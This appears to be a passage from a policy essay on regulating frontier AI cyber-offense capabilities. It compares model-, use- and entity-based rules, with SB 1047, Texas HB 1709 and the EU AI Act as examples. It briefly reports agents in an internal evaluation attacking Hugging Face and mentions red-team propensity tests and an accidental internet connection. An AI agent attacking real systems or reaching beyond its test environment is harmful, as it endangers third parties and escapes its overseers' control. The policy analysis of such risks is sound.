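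Restrictions are still useful because the frontier moves too. If developers keep restricting each new model and the lag stays the same, attackers who rely on open weights will always be 4 to 7 months behind the best defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor report a general view in cybersecurity that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. O'Keefe disputes the broader principle in a later essay, listed as *Widespread access to defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk*. For exploits, both views can be right at different times. An attacker may need only one unpatched server on the day a tool comes out, while defenders may need months to patch all of theirs.

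### Who should carry the duty?

The location of a capability also matters to lawmakers, who must decide whether a rule should cover models with certain properties, certain uses of AI, or the companies that develop the most powerful systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares these approaches and favours the last.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a later condition that the computing cost at least $100 million. They object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released the same month, outperformed many larger models at maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the limit. Models of this kind also improve when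 they have more time to think about a question, which measures of training don't count. Such a rule would also miss a group of small models that together can do what one large model does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applied to models based on their dangerous capabilities instead of computing power, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding them would bring the developers under the law. This is a serious problem for red teaming because the developer has the best access to the model and often pays for the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar worry about developers who would rather not build a strong attack pipeline.

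Use-based rules put the duty on whoever applies the system. Texas HB 1709, a bill considered until March 2025, would have required many businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording could have covered a company that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a rule adds little against cyberattacks, since breaking into computers is already a crime and anonymous attackers won't comply. It could also miss harm before release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation and had no customer.

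Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare this with financial regulation, where a bank's internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight, unlike a manufactured drug, which usually doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company can cover the theft of research secrets, staff vetting, the models it uses internally and the risks of combining models. In one of their examples, a developer has a strong agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger comes from using the two together.

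The spending limit also leaves gaps. A university group could build a scaffold like Incalmo, or fine-tune an open-weight model for attacks, for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. If much of a capability comes from the scaffold, the rule would cover the company that trained the model but not the people who made it dangerous. The rule may also not reach foreign developers of open-weight models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have a role, and they mostly leave open what regulated companies would have to do.

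The European Union mixes these approaches. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This trigger is a property of the model. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show how they will comply, calls for a wider analysis. It treats a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, and also considers factors such as tool access, how the developer releases the model, and human oversight.

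These categories fit red-team evidence fairly well. AISI's supply-chain tests would count as evidence about propensity, and an accidental internet connection as an affordance. But the duties fall on the model's provider, which may not know what scaffold or passwords a customer will add. A company that builds an attack tool around somebody else's model could escape these duties, unless it changes the model enough to become a provider itself. The provider can test likely scaffolds before release and share the results, but only the customer can check what the finished system can reach.
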